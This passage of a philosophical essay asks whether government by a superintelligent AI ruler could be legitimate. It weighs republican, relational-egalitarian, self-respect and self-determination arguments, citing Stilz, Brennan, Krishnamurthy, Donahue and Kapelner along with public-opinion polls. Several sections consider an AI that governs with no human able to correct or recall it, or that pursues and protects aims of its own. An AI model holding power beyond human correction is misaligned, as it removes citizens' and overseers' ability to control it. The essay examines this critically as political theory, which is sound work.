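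Few systems capable of governing a country would be fixed rules in this sense. A language model whose parameters never change is a fixed rule of a sort, but nobody can state the rule or reliably predict what it will produce in a new situation. Replacing officials who interpret vague laws with such a model transfers their discretion to it. The model has no career interests, but citizens lose much of the predictability that Sparks and Jayaram count as a benefit of automation. Their argument works much better for speed cameras and pension entitlements than for an AI that must respond to unforeseen wars and epidemics.

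If the AI serves its owners, they are above everyone else, because a handful of people can change the laws by changing the AI's instructions. The other citizens are equally powerless only in relation to one another. The owners would dominate them even without ever using this power, just as a kindly master still dominates his slave. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) argues that technology companies already have this kind of power on a smaller scale. Their advertising and social media algorithms can influence what people buy and how they vote, and users have little "antipower", meaning power over those who have power over them. States struggle to hold the companies to account, because the companies operate across borders and innovate faster than regulators can respond. Hamilton considers this argument compatible with the case for automation, since Sparks and Jayaram also require that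 citizens be able to challenge the system.

An owner in this sense could be a minister or the engineers who install updates, as well as a company, because anyone who can alter the AI while others cannot stands above them. There are only two ways to avoid this. Citizens could share control of the AI equally, which would make it an AI delegate. Or nobody could control it, even to repair it. AI rule therefore escapes the charge that some people rule over others only if nobody can correct the AI.

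The two theories disagree most clearly about an AI with aims of its own. Suppose it makes plans, adapts them and acts to protect them, but has no experiences and no interests that matter morally, and its aims are good and public, such as keeping citizens healthy and out of poverty. Republicans would see it as a kindly master. Rost argues that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor dominates citizens who cannot effectively contest what it does. He adds that people can contest power only if they can tell when an interference is arbitrary, and they might be unable to if the governor's thinking were far beyond theirs. He thinks better institutions could solve some of the problems of such a government, but that solving this one requires new political theory.

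On Kolodny's theory, nobody need be above anyone else, because no person would hold office. But such an AI could still produce a hierarchy. If it rewarded deference, citizens would have to court it, as Sparrow predicts when he compares them to dogs and cats pleasing their owners for food. Ingham's account of status would then seem to place the AI above them. An AI that responded to flattery might also create a class of courtiers, whom everyone else would need to please because they knew how to win it over. An AI that decided only by published standards, and that nobody could charm, would avoid both problems. Relational egalitarians would then have little to object to, but republicans would object as strongly as before.

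In the last case the AI has moral status, meaning that its interests matter for its own sake, perhaps because it can suffer. If what matters is that the ruler is an individual who counts morally, citizens would be subordinate to such an AI. The word "natural" in Kolodny's phrase seems to exclude it, but suppose an intelligent alien with thoughts and feelings became king. His subjects would have the same complaint as they would about a human king, and it would be odd if they lost that complaint on discovering that someone had built him.

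If the AI had moral status, it could also complain of inferiority, because citizens who could switch it off or rewrite its aims whenever they liked would be above it. Sparrow sees a "profound tension between AI's freedom and our own", which is greatest in this case. The AI would subordinate citizens if it ruled them, but if it were only their delegate, it might be their servant in a way that wrongs it. The egalitarian solution would be to give it one vote like everyone else, but then it would no longer govern.

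Legal recognition would not by itself give an AI this standing. Leshem (2026) argues in *Law's Shifting Circles* that the law need not treat everything as either a person or property, and can recognise a middle category of "epipersons", which could include trees, lakes and non-sentient AI systems. Being in this category would not by itself place an AI above citizens, just as legal protection does not place a lake above the people who live on its shores.

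### Whether standards for human officials apply to an AI

Even if an AI can't be anyone's superior, its rule might be illegitimate for another reason. John Danaher argues that rule by algorithms is illegitimate if the public cannot understand how the algorithms reach their decisions. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, thinks this too simple. In his view, opacity makes a government illegitimate only by leading officials to breach their obligations to the public or violate people's rights. For example, an official who refuses a woman a pension and won't tell her why has failed in a duty to her. But an algorithm does not seem to have such duties, so Volkov concludes that standards designed for human government do not apply to it with quite the same force. He takes this to show that critics of rule by algorithm need a different argument, not that such rule is legitimate.

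Critics of automated decision systems have some reason to take the challenge seriously. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that they have mostly invoked legitimacy without engaging with what political philosophers say about it.

Legitimacy, though, concerns enforcement as well as decisions, and an AI would not usually enforce its decisions alone. If the lorry driver refuses to pay the AI's fuel tax, a court official comes to take her lorry, and if she resists, police officers arrest her. These people have duties to her, including a duty to justify their actions, even though they act for something that has no duties. The same is true of the politicians who gave the AI its power and the engineers who keep it running. Even if Volkov's argument excuses the AI from the usual standards, the people who carry out its decisions must still meet them.

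Machines might one day also do the enforcing and maintenance. The driver could then demand a justification only from the people who had set up the system, and after they died nobody would owe her one.

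## Self-respect and what a form of government says about citizens

Even if an AI ruler is nobody's master or superior, citizens might think less of themselves for living under it. John Rawls argued that equal political liberties help protect people's self-respect. Other philosophers argue that a state insults citizens by giving them less power than their neighbours, even if it governs well. Both arguments concern what people can reasonably conclude about their own worth from their political rights.

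### Standing and ability

Self-respect, in the sense that matters here, is a secure sense of having the same standing as anyone else. It differs from esteem for one's own abilities, and people can keep it through any number of failures. A woman who loses every game at her chess club may conclude that she is bad at chess, but she has no reason to think that her life matters less than other members' lives, or that they may ignore her at meetings. A brilliant servant lacks self-respect if he thinks his life matters less than his employer's. Rawls sometimes wrote "self-esteem" when he meant self-respect, which makes the difference easy to miss.

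Rawls thinks citizens are equals because each has two "moral powers": a sense of justice, and the capacity to form and pursue an idea of a good life. He does not base equality on talent, and citizens need only enough of these powers to cooperate fully with others. Rawls never spelled out how self-respect supports an equal right to vote, so Meena Krishnamurthy filled in the missing steps in *Completing Rawls's Arguments for Equal Political Liberty and its Fair Value* (2013). The condensed argument is as follows.

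1. Citizens have a basic interest in developing and using their two moral powers.
2. People who lack a secure sense of their equal worth lose the will to pursue their aims, and with it the motivation to develop these powers.
3. This sense of worth depends on how others treat them, including through public institutions.
4. A state that gives some citizens less political power, when it could easily give everyone the same, treats their views about justice and the public good as worth less.
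5. People choosing principles for their society without knowing their own race, wealth or talents would avoid damage to self-respect "at almost any cost". They would therefore insist on equal political liberties.

Steps 2 and 3 are empirical. People without votes might be as motivated as everyone else, or the respect of family and colleagues might be enough for them. The philosopher Steven Wall thinks that equal civil liberties and a fair share of wealth could secure self-respect without equal political liberties. Stark (2012), in *Rawlsian Self-Respect*, discusses a similar objection, that people can pursue their ends without recognising their equal civil status. For example, a violinist who never thinks about politics may have no doubt that music is worth devoting her life to.

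Step 4 is an interpretation of what a state does, so surveys cannot settle it. Krishnamurthy argues that it matters whether people have good reason to feel diminished, not only whether they do. A woman whom the law bars from voting has that reason even if she would never have voted. But this makes the argument harder to complete, because if she doesn't feel diminished, she keeps her motivation, and step 2 no longer explains what she has lost.

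Queralt and González-Ricoy (2020) defend a more modest claim in *The ballot and the wallet*. They think nobody's self-respect can be fully secure without a fair chance of political influence, though someone without a vote may still have more self-respect than someone with one, because many things affect it. Their argument is that citizens who respect one another give reasons for the policies they support. When only men could vote, they could win elections without persuading any women, so they had less incentive to give women reasons. Some men may have done so anyway out of decency, but women could not count on it.

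Krishnamurthy also argues from results. If the rich control legislation, they may put rubbish dumps where the poor live, and the poor can then conclude that their interests count for less. She concedes that this argument would fail if unequal influence served everyone's interests equally well. It would also fail against an AI that distributed the dumps fairly, so only the argument about whose views count could be an objection to AI rule.

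### The red scarf

According to the expressive argument, a state wrongs citizens by publicly ranking them below others, even if it governs better as a result and nobody minds. The argument does not depend on claims about motivation. The political theorist Pablo Gilabert thinks that unequal rights to participate are an affront to a person's dignity whether or not she takes offence. Christopher Griffin calls the denial of an equal share of power "a public declaration of second-class citizenry". Even Nozick came to value voting as a symbol of people's equal dignity.

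The philosopher Jason Brennan (2016), in *Politics Is Not a Poem*, collects these statements to reject them. He once held the same view and called the vote "a badge of equal personhood". He tests the view by imagining a system that excludes poorly informed voters, consistently outperforms democracy and has no other faults. Anyone who still objects to this system because it labels some citizens less competent is relying on the expressive argument alone.

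In *The Expressive Meaning of Democracy*, Brennan answers by imagining that every government gives its citizens a red scarf at eighteen, which people treat as a sign of full membership in society. Gay people would have good reason to protest if a government refused them scarves. But human dignity doesn't depend on scarves, and if the dye turned out to be poisonous, people should find another sign. Brennan's real example is the Fore people of Papua New Guinea, who honoured their dead by eating them until they discovered that this spread a fatal disease. If universal suffrage leads to more war and poverty than the alternative, he thinks people should likewise stop treating the vote as a mark of equality and treat it like a plumbing licence.

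Brennan argues that if the meaning of a vote is a convention, people should judge the convention by its results. If the meaning is not a convention, his opponents have to prove it, and even then better government might matter more. He also thinks that reverence for political power does harm, as when Henry VIII fought wars for prestige that had no chance of making most of his subjects richer.

One answer is that people cannot change a convention overnight. Brennan himself grants that having a scarf matters as long as everyone thinks about scarves in this way. A parliament that disenfranchised poorly informed citizens next year, while the convention still held, would humiliate them, and employers and police officers might treat them worse as a result. *Impure Semiotic Objections to Markets* defends objections of this type to buying and selling certain goods, on the ground that a message can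 cause or constitute a wrong that is not itself about meaning. This is a good reason to be careful during a transition, but it would not apply to people who had grown up after the convention disappeared.

Layman (2016), in *Expressive Objections to Markets*, gives an answer that doesn't depend on the convention. He was replying to *Markets without Symbolic Limits*, where Brennan and Peter Jaworski make the same argument about markets, but his point applies equally to voting. Layman distinguishes symbolising disrespect from embodying it. A man who tells a cruel joke at his mother's expense disrespects her, even in a culture where people take such jokes as a sign of noble independence. A different convention would change what the joke symbolised, but not how he treated her. Similarly, a state that bars a woman from voting acts on the judgement that it may leave out her view of the common good,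 whatever people take the ban to symbolise.

Layman claims only that such objections survive Brennan's argument, not that any of them succeeds. Someone still has to show that the judgement behind the ban is disrespectful, and Brennan denies that it need be. In *Judgments of Superiority* (2016), he points out that he can think his plumber is better at plumbing without thinking him a better person, and he sees no reason to treat political judgement differently. If a man is choking in a shop, a surgeon there should say he knows best and take charge, and a bystander who wanted to toss a coin for the job because the two of them are equals would be behaving badly. Brennan thinks voters who insist on equal power while bad government ruins their country are like that bystander.

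But the surgeon does not take charge of the bystander, who can go home, whereas an electorate of well-informed citizens would take charge of everyone else. The scarf analogy has a similar weakness, because a scarf only marks status, while a vote is a share of power over other people. Even if everyone came to think of votes as plumbing licences, people with votes would still decide the taxes and prison sentences of people without them. Brennan cannot easily dismiss this, because in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* he argues that incompetent people should not vote on the grounds that voting gives them power over others. Queralt and González-Ricoy conclude that the harm to self-respect depends only partly on convention. Citizens who control laws that others cannot escape have less reason to take those people's views seriously, whatever votes mean in their culture.

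I think this is the strongest answer to Brennan, but it makes the expressive argument depend on relational equality. On this view, citizens without votes are right to feel insulted because other citizens really do have power over them. If nobody controlled an AI ruler, no citizen would have such power, and Brennan's opponents would need another reason to call the arrangement an insult.

### Who would be speaking, and to whom

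In the test case the AI does not appoint itself, so any message about citizens would come from the people who gave it power. If ministers handed power to an AI without asking anyone, they would deny everyone else a part in perhaps the most important political decision in their country's history. They would have ranked their own judgement above other citizens', even if they were as powerless as everyone else the next day.

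If citizens made the same choice in a referendum, they would be sending the message mostly to themselves. The minority who wanted to keep their votes could complain that they had lost, but they would have had an equal say in the decision. All these citizens' grandchildren would have a better complaint, because people who knew nothing about them would have decided that their political judgement would never count.

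Citizens might also draw conclusions about one another from the laws an AI made. Queralt and González-Ricoy discuss a similar question about dictatorships. When one man makes the laws, it seems unreasonable for gay subjects to infer from a ban on gay marriage that their neighbours look down on them. They partly accept this, but reply that even dictators need the support of some influential groups, and that a ban can lead people to look down on those it targets. An AI ruler might not need anyone's support, but its laws could shape opinion more than a dictator's, because citizens would have decades of evidence that it judged well. If it spent less on one region's schools because teachers were scarce there, people elsewhere might take this as proof that the region's children deserved less.

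### Graduates, doctors, chess programs and an AI judge of justice

Whether deference is demeaning depends partly on whose judgement ranks lower, on what subject, and whether people can decline to follow the advice.

| Deferring to | Whose judgement ranks lower | Subject | Can people decline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better-educated citizens with extra votes | Other citizens' | All of politics | No |
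| A doctor | The patient's | Health | Yes |
| A chess program | Every human player's | Chess | Yes |
| An AI on questions of justice | Everyone's | What people owe one another | Yes, if it only advises; no, under AI rule |

A patient who follows her doctor's advice is using her own judgement, since she can refuse treatment or find another doctor. Brennan's competence principle holds that it is unjust to force high-stakes decisions on people when the decision-makers are incompetent or morally unreasonable. His examples include a jury that ignores the evidence and a surgeon who doesn't know how to operate. Under this principle, a patient can object to an incompetent surgeon, but it doesn't follow that a competent one may operate without her consent.

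An AI that judged questions of justice better than anyone would be superior to both professors and school-leavers, so its superiority would not put either group below the other. Chess players already study with programs that can beat champions and beginners alike, and they have no reason to be ashamed of it. But justice differs from chess because nobody's standing in society depends on chess, while for Rawls a sense of justice is part of what makes people equals.

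Even so, Rawls's theory suggests that a better judge of justice need not threaten anyone's standing. He requires citizens to have only enough of this capacity to cooperate fully with others, and they would still have enough if a machine had more. Krishnamurthy uses the same threshold to argue that murderers who lose the vote need not lose their self-respect as citizens, because their crimes show that they fall below it. By this reasoning, ordinary citizens would have good reason to feel diminished if a state took away their votes because it considered them unfit to cooperate as equals, but much less reason if it openly accepted that they were fit and claimed only that the AI did better.

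The type of question matters too. The lorry driver can rely on an AI to predict how much traffic a fuel tax will prevent, as she relies on a doctor. But if the AI decides that villagers without buses should bear part of the cost, she may want to know why, especially if she has to defend the tax to a neighbour who will lose his job. If she can tell him only that the AI has an excellent record, she cannot give him the kind of justification that Queralt and González-Ricoy think citizens owe one another. Someone who deferred like this on every public question would make little use of her sense of justice in politics, though Wall points out that people can also develop it in families and workplaces.

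### Whether a judgement about everyone can insult anyone

Krishnamurthy's main example is a racial minority that cannot vote while the majority can. If all citizens were equally powerless, the minority would no longer have less power than the majority, which would remove the most familiar kind of insult.

A law can insult people without treating anyone worse than anyone else. If a law forbade all adults, including the legislators, to marry without a computer's permission, each of them could complain that the state was treating her like a child, even though it treated everyone else the same way. AI rule could insult everyone in this way, depending on what judgement, in Layman's sense, it embodied.

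Citizens who appoint an AI delegate judge that it decides better than they do, which is true in the test case. Citizens who establish AI rule also judge that they and their descendants should have no power to recall the AI, even if it begins to govern badly. The AI's record does not support this second judgement. If citizens can recognise decades of good results, they can presumably recognise bad ones. AI rule therefore treats them as less capable than the case for trusting the AI assumes, and they can reasonably complain about this even though nobody ranks above anyone else.

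A defender of AI rule could reply that citizens might panic and vote out a good AI, and that people sensibly limit their own choices to guard against their weaknesses. But in Pettit's example, a drinker who gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet can have it back at a day's notice. A country could similarly guard against panic by requiring two votes, a year apart, to remove the AI. A permanent arrangement would be less insulting to the people who chose it, but not to those born later.

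The freedom to emigrate would help only a little. Queralt and González-Ricoy note that moving abroad is burdensome and puts the migrant under another state's power. A citizen who had to leave her home and language to regain a vote could still complain about having to give them up, and if every country had an AI ruler, moving would not regain her a vote.

### What people think of decisions by AI

Surveys can show how widely people object to decisions by AI, but not whether people have good reason to feel insulted. The nearest recent counterpart to the 2021 survey of support for replacing politicians is a December 2025 poll of young Americans. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of young voters would give artificial intelligence government power* found that 49% of respondents opposed putting an advanced AI in charge of public policy, including 35% of all respondents who were strongly opposed. It also found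 that 56% opposed letting such a system determine people's rights, including rights of speech and religion, while 36% supported it.

The Christian Post's *41 percent young adults support giving AI broad govt powers* reports that the poll covered 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 and had a margin of error of three percentage points. Its co-sponsor was the Heartland Institute, an advocacy group. The Washington Times (2025) reported that 55% of conservatives, 45% of moderates and 28% of liberals supported AI control of most policy. Heartland's Donald Kendal attributed the result to young voters' belief that the current system is failing them. If he is right, many supporters were rejecting politicians more than they were admitting that a machine has better judgment than they do. The result still suggests that many people do not see handing power to an AI as an intolerable insult, which is what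 Brennan would expect if the link between votes and dignity is a convention.

Other surveys show more reluctance. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that people are somewhat comfortable with AI having a role, but not with it making the final decision. Between 76% and 77% wanted employers, companies and schools to disclose when AI evaluated people or made decisions about them, and fewer than 6% disagreed. The share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. People may want disclosure because they think decision-makers owe them an explanation, or because they want to catch mistakes.

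*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compared two waves of a survey and found that people had become less willing to accept decisions by AI. The topics included loans, insurance premiums, hiring, medical diagnosis, ending therapy and releasing prisoners. But respondents were told to think of existing systems and their obvious further developments, not systems that surpass human intelligence. Their answers therefore reveal little about how they would regard the much better judge in the test case.

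People also seem to care about the AI's role. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2020 experiment in Germany by Starke and Lünich. Participants considered AI less legitimate than human decision-makers overall, but more legitimate when it supported officials than when it replaced them. They consistently rejected decisions by AI alone.

Researchers have mostly asked about acceptance, trust and control, which are different from self-respect. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) had 1,201 people in Britain read scenarios about government operations, then measured their trust in government and their sense of losing control. Participants responded to a statement that "anonymous forces beyond my control" made the decisions that affected their lives. Agreement would support the republican complaint about domination more directly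 than Rawls's claim about self-worth, because a person can feel that she has lost control without feeling that she matters less.

Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested something closer to mutual respect in an experiment with 181 participants. An AI interviewer collected people's personal experiences of policy issues, and an interactive display showed those experiences alongside predicted support for each policy. All the participants then received decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who had used the display considered the process more legitimate, and reported more trust and a better understanding of other people's views. The sample was small, and the experiment measured perceived rather than actual legitimacy, but the AI did help citizens hear one another's reasons.

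## A people's claim to govern itself and to make its own mistakes

The arguments so far concern whether others treat individuals as equals, who has power over them, and what they can conclude about their own worth. Another argument appeals to collective self-determination, which means that a people decides its own laws and institutions without outside control. Philosophers have mostly discussed it in connection with colonies, whose rulers often claimed to govern better than the inhabitants would. It is easy to say what was wrong with colonial rule where that claim was false, but the cases that bear on AI are those in which it is true.

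### A benevolent annexation

Suppose a prosperous, well-run country annexes a poorer neighbour without bloodshed. Ten years later the neighbour's people live longer, their courts are honest, and they vote on the same terms as everyone else in the enlarged country. Many people would say the annexed people still have a complaint, but it isn't obvious what it is.

Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, rejects two explanations of why colonies were entitled to independence. One is that their rulers treated them unjustly. The rulers of the Congo clearly did under King Leopold of Belgium, when officials held families hostage until the men had collected enough rubber. But some colonial powers tried to reform. In 1919 the League of Nations set up a system under which countries ruling certain territories had to report every year to a commission, which investigated abuses and publicised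 them. If the commission had ended every abuse, then on this explanation the inhabitants would have had nothing left to object to. Similarly, an audit of an AI ruler could show that it governed fairly, but not that it had a right to govern.

The other explanation is that colonies had no votes. Stilz tests it by imagining that in 2011 France overthrew Muammar Qaddafi, annexed Libya, governed it justly and gave Libyans the same rights as the French. No Libyan would rank below anyone else, and although each would vote alongside 72 million others instead of 6 million, her chance of changing a result would be no smaller than a German's or an American's. A joint referendum on the annexation would not help, because the French could carry it on their own. Stilz thinks the Libyans would still have a claim to their own country. Ireland elected members of the British House of Commons from 1801 until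 1922, and France gave Algerians the vote in the 1950s, yet people at the time widely saw Irish and Algerian independence as just causes.

An egalitarian might answer that Libyans would be a persistent minority in Christiano's sense, and so would not have an equal say. That may be true of many annexed peoples, but the complaint doesn't depend on it. If Libyan members often held the balance of power in the French parliament and got most of what they asked for, Libyans could still object that nobody asked whether they wanted to join France.

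Altman and Wellman (2009) argue in *A liberal theory of international justice* that a people jointly holds a right against outside interference. A state has a right to run its own affairs if it adequately protects its members' human rights and respects everyone else's, and this right is not a sum of individual rights. They compare it to the rights of Jane and Jack, ordinary, conscientious parents whose neighbours know much more about education. The neighbours may not overrule them about their children's schooling, or even weigh their better knowledge against the parents' right, because the wrong that interference would do to Jane and Jack is enough to rule it out. Interfering with a state wrongs its individual members, since the state has no life of its own that could go well or badly.

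Altman and Wellman would not say that Libya under Qaddafi had a right to govern itself, because his government did not protect human rights. But they also hold that any group willing and able to run a state that protects human rights may form one, even by leaving a state that already treats it well. Libyans under French rule could therefore demand independence if they met this condition. Once a country protects human rights adequately, it may govern itself no matter how much better someone else would do it, even if that means keeping a mediocre health service.

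This complaint can hold even where the egalitarian ones fail. Under AI rule citizens are equally powerless, and if Kolodny is right that only a person can be someone's superior, they have no superior. But the Libyans in Stilz's case had no superior either, and they still lacked a government of their own. Citizens under AI rule might lack one too.

The comparison is limited because France is another people, with its own elections and purposes, while an AI need not belong to any people. If a foreign government or company built and ran the AI, AI rule would be much like annexation, and the citizens of a small country that could not build its own system would have good reason to see it that way. If citizens built the AI themselves and voted to install it, no outsider would have imposed it on them, and they could object only that they no longer made their own laws.

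### Laws as a people's own doing

Stilz explains why annexation is wrong by distinguishing two interests people have in their institutions. As "takers" they want good government, and as "makers" they want to be among those who create and sustain it. A state works only because most people pay their taxes, obey the law and cooperate with the police without anyone forcing them. Each does so knowing that others do too, so they sustain the state together. If they do this willingly, Stilz argues, the state has a value for them that an equally just replacement would lack. If Argentina annexed Brazil, a tourist there could follow Argentine law instead, since she just needs some system of law to be in force, but a Brazilian who valued what she and her fellow citizens had made would have lost it.

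Some people take no such interest in their state. Albert Einstein reportedly compared his allegiance to a government with his relationship to a life insurance company. Stilz predicts that most people would protest even a benevolent annexation, but concedes that objections to imperial rule would be much weaker if most people were like Einstein.

Her most useful example for AI comes from her own university. She often disagrees with her colleagues about whom to hire, but she prefers to decide with them. If the dean overruled them, she would feel disrespected even if he appointed the candidate she had wanted. A citizen would be in a similar position if an AI ruler enacted exactly the policies she would have voted for.

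Lechterman reports that some philosophers defend democracy against his algocrat by arguing that policies that did not come from citizens' own agency would alienate them from the world those policies created. Citizens could not fully see themselves in that world, even if the AI reliably served their interests. Lechterman is unsure how much this matters, and suspects many people would accept such alienation in return for a dramatic reduction in injustice.

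People can have good reason to accept a policy and still object that they did not make it. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* argues that it would be hard to justify not using AI's power to distribute the costs and benefits of social life better than people can, as long as everyone affected has good reason to accept its outputs. But Stilz has good reason to accept the dean's appointment of her preferred candidate, and she still minds that the dean made the choice.

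It is less clear that AI rule must alienate citizens. Stilz requires only that institutions protect basic rights and that a wide majority actually support them while free to form and express dissenting views. She says explicitly that this does not require full democracy. Citizens who could freely criticise their AI ruler, but still supported it and willingly paid its taxes, would seem to meet her conditions. Yet in her hiring example, even if her colleagues willingly taught whatever classes the dean assigned, his appointments would still not be their own decisions. The example therefore supports a stronger requirement than her theory does, that people share in making decisions as well as in carrying them out.

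If citizens became alienated from an AI ruler, Stilz's theory might give them only a weak claim to remove it. She compares a colony to a woman whose husband used to be an alcoholic. He may now be sober and loving, but it is reasonable for her to want to leave because of their past. Where a group has no such history, as in Quebec, she thinks its alienation still counts but may justify less. People whom an AI had governed well for decades would have no history of oppression by it to resent. Stilz also confines the claim to groups that live in one territory and have representative institutions, so dissenters scattered across the country would have no claim.

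Relying on how people feel creates another difficulty. *Unwanted Compatriots* (2021) argues that in her later work Stilz is inconsistent about how much weight to give a group's felt desire not to share its politics with certain other people. Feelings of alienation could also count against democracy. Voters who are tired of their politicians and fond of their AI are more alienated from parliament than from the AI, and this may be true of some of the young Americans who told pollsters they would put AI in charge. The argument from alienation supports democracy only if it depends on whether citizens really have a part in making the laws, whatever they feel about it.

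### The right to do wrong

The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in 1981 that a person can, without contradiction, have a right to do something wrong. Suppose a man wins a lottery and spends everything on racehorses, though he knows of a charity that desperately needs money. He may be acting wrongly, but nobody is entitled to take the winnings from him. *Rights to Do Wrong*, a set of Pomona College course notes on Waldron's article, explains this by distinguishing two senses of "right". In one sense, a person has a right to do something if it isn't wrong for him to do it. In the other, he has a right to do it if other people have a duty not to stop him, even if he ought not to do it. Waldron also made the stronger claim that there must be rights of this second kind to do wrong. A right to vote, for example, would be pointless if it covered only votes for the better candidate.

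A democrat could extend the idea to a whole people as follows.

1. A person can have a right to make a choice even if it is the wrong one.
2. A people is an agent that makes choices about its common affairs.
3. When a people decides, its citizens govern themselves, including those who lost the vote.
4. The people that makes a mistake is the one that suffers from it.
5. So nobody may take over a people's decisions merely because they would make fewer mistakes.

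One objection to the first step, attributed to a student in the Pomona notes, is that Waldron shows only that people have a right against some kinds of interference. Friends may still argue with the lottery winner or refuse to go to the races with him. This narrower right is enough for the argument, because AI rule takes the decision away altogether. But it gives a people no right to be spared good advice, so an AI adviser may repeatedly tell voters that they are about to make a mistake.

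The second step requires something that can act as a people. Altman and Wellman describe a state as a politically organised population living in one territory, and reject the idea that it is a sort of giant person. Stilz thinks a people comes into existence when citizens cooperate in shared institutions and come to value doing so. David Miller objects that Kantian theories like hers can explain self-determination only by quietly relying on the political identities they claim to do without. His objection is serious for anyone deciding whether the Scots or the Québécois are a people, but it matters less here, because an AI would usually take over an existing country whose citizens already regard themselves as a people.

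The third step is the weakest. A driver who voted against the fuel tax must pay it because other people wanted it, unlike someone who chooses to spend her own money on racehorses. Estlund says that democratic theorists have long sought a "Holy Grail", a proof that proper democracy avoids ruling people against their will, and he doubts that anyone has found it. Stilz's example of the hiring committee shows that someone who loses a vote may still prefer the group to decide, but not that she governs herself when it decides against her. Altman and Wellman do not need the third step, because they hold that the right belongs to the group and does not rest on each citizen's consent. But then they cannot use each person's right to run her own life to support the group's right, and Waldron's argument will be of little help to someone who doubts that groups have basic rights.

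The fourth step is often false. A bad school policy mostly harms children, who cannot vote, and a bad sentencing law harms prisoners, who often can't either. Many other mistakes harm future generations and foreigners. Even Waldron's lottery winner has no right to rob a shop, and states enforce laws by force, much as a robber uses force, though often with better reason. A legislature that imprisons innocent people cannot defend itself by saying it was entitled to make its own mistakes.

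The parents in Altman and Wellman's example are a better model than the lottery winner because their mistakes, like a democracy's, fall largely on somebody else. They keep their right to decide because they are careful enough, but what counts as careful enough depends on the help available. If a doctor had been right about every child in the village for thirty years, parents who ignored her warning and lost a child would look negligent, even if the same decision would have been excusable before she arrived. Her record may justify overruling parents about a particular operation, but it doesn't entitle her to bring up the child. An excellent AI adviser would similarly make some of a democracy's mistakes harder to excuse, without gaining a right to govern.

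### A record of moral achievement

The Pomona notes defend the right to do wrong partly by arguing that making the right choice loses some of its value if the wrong one is impossible. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, makes a related argument about whole peoples. He first argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy would no longer apply if the ruler were an AI more likely to decide correctly than any humans, individually or collectively.

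The republican objection to uncontrolled power applies to an AI as much as to a human expert. So does Estlund's objection to the expert/boss fallacy, the mistake of inferring a right to rule from expertise. Objections to human experts' class bias and to their power over other citizens plausibly don't carry over to AI.

Donahue then argues that no form of epistocracy, including AI rule, gives peoples, as opposed to individuals, an adequate opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement. He calls this the Collective Moral Achievement Objection and considers it a new reason to value democracy. Suppose one country ends child labour after decades of campaigning, in which voters gradually accept that they will have to pay more for their clothes. In another, an AI ruler ends it by decree on its first day. The children are better off in the second country, because they stop work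 sooner. But the people there were only lucky in their ruler, so they can't be proud of the change in the way the people of the first country can.

Under AI rule, people could still raise children well, found charities and nurse the sick, so an individualist might ask why it matters whether a people achieves anything collectively. But some things can be achieved only by a people acting through its laws. No charity can abolish slavery or give women the vote, and people who campaign for these changes usually want their country to change its mind, not merely to have someone overrule it.

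Citizens under AI rule might also share credit for its achievements. An army that carries out a brilliant general's plan despite heavy losses has done something admirable, although it did not draw up the plan. Similarly, if an AI ruler imposed rationing to save a neighbouring country from famine, and people willingly went hungry when they could easily have cheated, they would deserve some of the credit. AI rule would therefore remove only the part of a people's moral record that comes from deciding what ought to be done, though that part is large when the question is a difficult moral one.

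A more troubling objection is that a people can achieve something morally only if it is free to fail, and its failures usually harm others. Ending child labour is an achievement partly because the country had allowed it. The children who worked in factories in those decades could reasonably say that giving voters the opportunity to improve did not justify the damage to their health. Donahue's objection is more persuasive for choices where the worse option does nobody grave harm, such as how much a rich country should spend on its museums, but those choices also offer less to be proud of.

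Donahue thinks his objection should guide the use of digital technology in politics, however good the technology becomes at finding correct decisions. The objection seems to allow an AI adviser, since a person can take advice and still deserve credit for acting on it. But she deserves less credit if she never considers refusing the advice. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) asks who would be qualified to resist a judgement that everyone regarded as superintelligent, and warns of blind deference. A parliament that passed every AI recommendation unread would deserve little more credit than the subjects of an AI ruler. Citizens would have to understand enough of the reasons for a policy to adopt it as their own.

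### Ruling as a service to fellow citizens

In *Ruling together*, Kapelner (2021) argues that democracy is valuable because of what citizens do for one another. People in a modern society depend on strangers for almost everything, so its basic rules can do each of them great good or great harm. In a democracy, citizens rule together, and by trying to rule justly they act for one another's good. Kapelner calls this mutual service and considers it valuable in itself. He thinks citizens would lack it if an outsider provided the rules, even if those rules were just and citizens lived as equals under them. He argues that only people who make the rules together can serve one another in the way that suits fellow citizens, and that only democracy includes all citizens in making them.

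Suppose a lorry driver votes for a fuel tax that will cost her money because it will pay for buses in villages she has never visited. She has done something for the villagers, and they may do something for her when parliament next considers road safety. Under AI rule, she might pay the same tax and the villages might get the same buses, but no citizen would have made that decision. Making everyone equally powerless would not replace what is lost, since people with no power over the rules cannot use them to help one another. Kapelner believes that arguments from equality and autonomy do not justify a strong enough commitment to democracy, and his own argument applies more directly to an AI ruler than they do.

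Serving one another through politics is worth something even when an AI would do somewhat better. One objection is that someone who really wanted to help the villagers would let the AI decide, since it would give them better buses, just as people who love their children take them to a doctor instead of treating them at home. But people can also care about who helps them. An elderly man may reasonably prefer his family's care at home to a nursing home with more skilful staff, because it matters to him that his own children are looking after him. This preference becomes less reasonable if they keep forgetting his medicine, and if they keep him at home for the sake of their own feelings, they aren't serving him at all. Mutual service through politics likewise loses its value when citizens insist on ruling at the expense of those they are supposed to serve.

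The argument also assumes that voters care about one another. People who vote only to lower their own taxes do not serve others by voting, though they could start to at the next election. Because Kapelner values ruling together justly, his argument gives citizens a reason to want good advice. If an AI showed the lorry driver which bus routes would help the most people, her vote would serve them better. He accepts that this value is not always decisive and that emergencies may outweigh it.

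### Peoples that choose not to be democracies

If a people is entitled to govern itself, it may decide against democracy. Many peoples have fought for independence under kings or single parties, and it would be strange to say they weren't entitled to it. Altman and Wellman accept this consequence and deny that there is a human right to democracy. They argue that a state that chooses a non-democratic government that protects human rights does not necessarily wrong the citizens who would have preferred to vote. On their view, a people could choose an AI ruler as it might choose a king, and outsiders would have to respect the choice.

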